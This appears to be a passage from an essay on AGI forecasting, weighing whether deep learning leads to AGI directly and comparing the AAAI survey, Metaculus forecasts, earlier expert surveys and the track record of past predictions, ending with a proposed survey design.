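|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a record on a coding test | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| An agent's time horizon reaches one working month by the end of 2027 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
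| By 2030 an LLM-based system learns an unfamiliar job over six months about as well as a person | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| By 2030 no such system has done so | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Scores stop rising for two years while training compute keeps growing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

Record benchmark scores are little evidence about whether deep learning leads to AGI directly or only helps indirectly, because almost everyone now expects them, including people who think LLMs will stop short of AGI. New results in mathematics are somewhat more informative, since critics had said they wouldn't happen. But a critic can, without contradiction, expect LLMs to master anything a program can check and still fail elsewhere. Revenue and investment are no evidence either way, because they would grow if deep learning led directly to AGI, and they are also what its help would consist of if it were only indirect.

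If LLMs double the speed of AI research, AGI may come sooner on both the direct and the incidental route. This would raise each route's chance of producing AGI by 2035, but the weights need not change. Raising the incidental route's chance from 0.35 to 0.5 would lift the original total from 0.53 to about 0.58.

The results that could change the weights a great deal would come from testing abilities that today's networks seem to lack, such as learning over months or working on a kind of problem that nobody could have trained them for. Such tests are slow and expensive, which may be why companies publish so few of them. A success would need the same checks as the ARC-AGI scores, because it could be due to notes, software written by people or hidden practice.

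Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If ten mathematics benchmarks all improve because of one new training method, the improvements are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Suppose a forecaster treated them as independent, and considered each one twice as likely if deep learning is the direct route as if it is only an indirect help. The forecaster would then raise the weight on the direct route from 0.6 to more than 0.999.

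## What surveys and prediction platforms report

A forecaster with no firm view of the routes could use other people's probabilities, but two much-quoted results seem to contradict each other. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a study of the field's future, and 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* had received forecasts from 267 people by the autumn of 2024, with a median of 95%.

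### How both can be right

AAAI asked about scaling alone, while Barnett's Metaculus question covered deep learning as a whole, so the same person could give very different answers to the two. Someone might see a 10% chance that the first AGI will be a larger version of present systems, 30% that it will combine known methods in a new way, 50% that it will need new ideas within deep learning, and 10% that it will have another method at its core. That person would tick "unlikely" on AAAI's form and enter 90% on Metaculus.

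People who quote the 76% often drop this distinction. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows "current AI approaches" to language models. AAAI's own commentary describes the answers more broadly, as doubt about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient. The answers don't show what respondents thought was missing. A researcher who wanted only to add lasting memory could have ticked the same box as one who wanted to start over with a logic-based approach.

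Another AAAI result is harder to reconcile with Metaculus. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of respondents said at least 50%. About a quarter said at least 75%. If the majority is right, much of the first AGI's reasoning might happen outside any neural network, so the AGI could fail the composition test.

But it is unclear whether the percentage refers to a share of the code, the computation or the steps in an argument, and a language model that calls a theorem prover would score very differently on each. Respondents also chose which themes to answer, so people who work on symbolic reasoning were probably more likely to answer the questions on reasoning. Slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents answered them, and 79% of these said the topic was relevant to their own research.

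Because of the same freedom to choose, the 76% isn't necessarily a share of all 475 respondents. Only 36% answered in another chapter of the study, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If between 36% and 55% answered the questions about AGI, that would be about 170 to 260 people.

### Who answered, and under what conditions

Two thirds of AAAI's respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They know the technical problems, but few of them can train a large model. Their work would matter less if scaling were enough, which gives them a reason to doubt that it is. Staff at AI companies have the opposite incentive. These incentives don't show that anyone answered dishonestly, but a survey of company staff might well have produced a different figure.

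Anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus, where people earn points for accuracy. According to Sarma and colleagues, the platform's combined forecasts have been well calibrated on questions that have resolved. Barnett's question can't resolve until somebody builds an AGI, so forecasters have had no feedback on it and little reason to revise an old answer. The page also shows the community's 95% next to the control for entering a forecast, so the 267 answers are not fully independent.

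The mean forecast on Metaculus was about 85%, ten points below the median, so a minority must have given much lower probabilities. If every forecaster had answered either 95% or 5%, about one in nine would have chosen 5%.

Barnett's question also assumes there will be a first AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can still say what it would most likely be built from, but would naturally answer "very unlikely" in the AAAI survey. Some of the 76% may therefore reflect doubts about AGI in general. The verbal scale also hides differences, since "unlikely" can mean 5% to one respondent and 30% to another.

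People's forecasts of when AGI will arrive also affect their answers about whether deep learning will be the method. Forecasters could agree that deep learning has a 95% chance of being the method if AGI arrives by 2040 and a 70% chance if it arrives later, yet give different overall probabilities because they disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive by 2040.

| Chance of AGI by 2040, if it ever comes | Chance that the first AGI uses deep learning |
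|---|---|
| 95% | 94% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 20% | 75% |

They don't disagree about any method, yet their answers to Barnett's question differ by almost twenty points. A platform that attracts people who expect AGI soon will tend to produce a high figure. The definition of AGI also affects the figure. Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus's criteria for its AGI date questions are easier to meet than many definitions, and deep learning is more likely to meet easy criteria before a rival method appears.

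### Questions about method and questions about dates

Few other researchers have asked which methods might lead to artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom included the question in a questionnaire they sent out in 2012 and 2013, and reported the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) records the estimates of Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on AI safety. Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed experts about the limits of deep learning for her paper *Deep Limitations?* (2021).

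Other well-known results are about the speed of AI progress. Since 2012, Robin Hanson, the economist who doubts that a few big insights will complete AI, has asked researchers he meets how far their subfields have come. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly questions a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. In June 2026, it published the panel's latest forecast dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

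Every row of this table except FRI's is history.

| Source and date | Sample | Question | Answer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people invited | Which "research approaches that might contribute the most" to high-level machine intelligence? Several choices allowed | Cognitive science 48%, neural networks 40%, a completely unknown method 33% | Method |
| Hanson, from 2012 | A dozen or so AI researchers | How much of the way to human-level ability has your subfield come in 20 years? | Usually 5–10% | Speed |
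| Gleave, August 2019 | One researcher | Will small variants of current techniques lead to AGI? | 10–20% | Method |
| Cremer, 2021 | 25 experts | What are the limitations of deep learning? | 40 limitations and five sources of disagreement | Method |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | When is there an even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 | Date |
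| FRI, April–May 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | If AGI comes before 2100, when? | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Date |

Müller and Bostrom's percentages can't serve as weights for the routes, because the average respondent ticked almost five boxes. The percentages also depend on the sample, since 46% of the people Müller and Bostrom had met at AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), but none of the much-cited AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom had thought that people who favoured a certain approach might also predict different dates, but they found no relevant correlation. This is surprising if the choice of method changes the date as much as most forecasting models imply. Perhaps respondents chose a year first and thought about methods separately.

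AI Impacts also recorded Gleave's estimate of a 40–50% chance that a typical AI researcher of 2019 could read a thesis describing the first AGI and understand it without much trouble, and about a 50% chance that the first AGI would be radically different. His 10–20% estimate for small variants applied if the right algorithms already exist and need only a few tricks and more compute. The wider 40–50% category allowed completely different algorithms but no deep new theory. He put deep learning with reinforcement learning in that category too, since someone from the 1970s could have understood it.

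One of his reasons was that AI had gone through several fashions, including hand-written rules, expert systems and Bayesian methods, so it would be surprising if the current one were right. That argument applies equally to whatever comes next. His other, more specific reasons were that networks had poor memory, needed too many examples, struggled to transfer skills between tasks, and often failed when engineers moved them from a simulation to a real robot. He still called current techniques the best bet among the known ones.

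Cremer's paper explains more about why experts disagree than about how many are on each side. She traced the disagreement to open scientific questions about abstraction, generalisation, causal explanation, planning and learning from intervening in the world. Optimists and pessimists often accepted that a limitation existed but disagreed about whether it would disappear as networks improved. This describes LeCun's dispute with the companies better than a vote count would.

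Hanson estimated a date from his respondents' answers by assuming progress at a constant speed. A subfield that covers 5–10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 to 400 years to cover all of it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He distrusted the 40 or 50 years that researchers usually gave, because people tend to be overconfident about distant and abstract things. However, a new method would break the assumption of constant speed, and the people he asked in 2012 were mostly describing progress made without modern deep learning.

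Answers to the AI Impacts surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* gives the definition of "high-level machine intelligence" used since 2016, which is met when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2023, respondents asked about full automation gave a median date 69 years later than those asked about high-level machine intelligence, a gap that is hard to explain if the machines would be cheaper at everything.

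The 2023 survey also came close to the counterfactual test. AI Impacts asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if some input, such as researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs or the improvement in algorithms, had been half as large. Respondents thought a slower fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, but AI Impacts did not ask them to imagine a decade without deep learning.

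FRI's dates depend on a demanding definition of AGI, as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The dates of 2050 and 2047 apply only in that case, so the median unconditional date would be later. None of these figures distinguishes between deep learning leading directly to AGI in 20 years and a new method that takes 20 years to find.

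### Two readings and three types of forecaster

The interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in May 2024, describes a dispute over whether developers can keep progress rapid by scaling and refining existing techniques, or whether substantial further progress requires research breakthroughs. It does not choose between these views, and people who hold either one could expect AGI to develop from today's neural networks. The 2026 edition focuses on the speed of progress and treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration before 2030 as all plausible.

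Sarma and colleagues divide forecasters into three types:

- **Scaling maximalists** expect more compute, with AI systems helping in the research, to bring AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the example.
- **Paradigm shift advocates** think deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough by itself. The group includes LeCun and, at its sceptical end, Marcus.
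- **Economic skeptics** may expect AGI soon or late, but think that it will change the economy slowly.

People who answer "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and give 95% on Metaculus belong in the middle group. Sarma and colleagues say this group believes that the path to AGI runs through deep learning. On that description, the scaling maximalists and the paradigm shift advocates both expect a direct route. The economic skeptics disagree with them instead about what happens after the technology works.

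Byrnes fits none of the three types. The middle group is also too broad, because members who want a radical departure from current methods may not share the group's supposed common belief.

Sarma and colleagues found and corrected false citations and overconfident claims in the drafts that language models had written for them. They call the types idealised and don't say how many forecasters belong to each. The types are useful labels, but they aren't survey results, and the fact that there are three is no reason for a forecaster to give each a third of the probability.

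### How past forecasts have turned out

The people who expected human-level AI soonest have often been wrong about the date. In the early 1970s the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists (results reproduced in Müller and Bostrom). About one in six expected computers to match adult human intelligence within 20 years, by the early 1990s. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later Anthropic put the share of its own code written by AI at just over 80%. Amodei was wrong about the timing, but far closer than most people would have guessed.

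He has also said that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Less than three months of 2026 remain, but because he said "could", the forecast won't be wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of the year. Many statements from company leaders are hedged in the same way, so they are seldom proved wrong.

Sceptics have been poor at predicting what neural networks would be able to do. Gleave said in August 2019 that deep learning was slowing down, and OpenAI announced GPT-3 nine months later. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He can reply that he was writing about reliability and reasoning, and that companies did have to add reinforcement learning and tools. Still, taken literally, the title was a poor guide to the next four years. Hanson said in 2019 that he would be very surprised to find any researcher with broad experience of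 AI who thought AGI was close. Hassabis, who has worked in the field for well over a decade, now expects it within two to three years.

Forecasts that have resolved show the same tendency. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, but it solved 50.3%. They expected a top score of 57.1% on MMLU, and the best model scored 67.5%.

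FRI ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced in July 2025 that their AI systems had reached that standard. The experts had come closer than the superforecasters, but they too had thought it very unlikely. In 2026 FRI wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

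The panel's experts disagree widely about the near future. In 2025 a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. OpenAI's claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow concerns one of those problems. If mathematicians accept that it meets the prize's conditions, a result that the second group thought unlikely by 2040 will have come 14 years before that date.

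These errors concern the speed of progress on tests, and someone could have predicted every score correctly while being wrong about what AGI requires. There is much less evidence about how well people predict methods. Müller and Bostrom's survey began weeks after AlexNet won its contest. Advances since then have come mainly from neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, but each of these was chosen by fewer than 40% of respondents. Cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience were each more popular, though they have contributed far less to present systems. If AGI develops from today's neural networks, most respondents will have overlooked a method that was already starting to work when they were surveyed.

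Economic skeptics have a mixed record so far. Factories took two to four decades to show large productivity gains from electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. That growth shows that adoption can start faster than in the past, but not how quickly productivity gains will follow, because gaining users is only the beginning of reorganising a company.

Forecast dates for AGI have meanwhile moved much closer. AI Impacts' median date moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The Metaculus median was about 50 years away in 2020 and about seven in early 2026. The superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament had a median of 2081, more than three decades later than those on its current panel, although the two questions aren't identical. These changes don't fit well with critics' frequent claim that AGI always seems to be about 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues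 call that pattern moving horizon bias, but note that the evidence for it comes from a small dataset.

All these groups read the same news and often each other's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They underreacted to deep learning in 2012 and may be overreacting to chatbots now. But they revised their dates after specific predictions had turned out too cautious, which is a good reason to revise.

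### What a better question would ask

Like the 2020 LessWrong poll, a better survey would define AGI, but it would also list the techniques that count as known. It would then ask each person to divide 100% among these possibilities for the first AGI:

1. It is a larger version of present systems, with no other important change.
2. It combines techniques on the list in a new way.
3. It still learns and reasons mainly with layered networks, but needs a technique that isn't on the list.
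4. It has something other than neural networks at its core.
5. Nobody ever builds one.

AAAI's question covers only the first item. The sum of the first three, divided by the sum of all the items except the last, can be compared with the 95% on Metaculus. If the same people had answered both questions in this form, the apparent contradiction would either have disappeared or turned out to be a real disagreement about the fourth item.

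Respondents should also give a separate date for each possibility instead of one date for AGI. Those who assign some probability to the fourth possibility should say how many years sooner or later the new method would arrive if deep learning research had stopped in 2012. No large survey has asked this, so nobody knows what share of experts expect an incidental contribution or a detour.

Small changes in wording can move the median by decades, so the organisers should give different versions to random halves of the sample and publish both sets of results. They should also include questions that will resolve within two or three years, such as whether the best system at learning an unfamiliar job will update its own parameters while it works. A good record on those questions would give readers some reason to prefer one expert's weights to another's, though it wouldn't prove that the expert is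 right about AGI.
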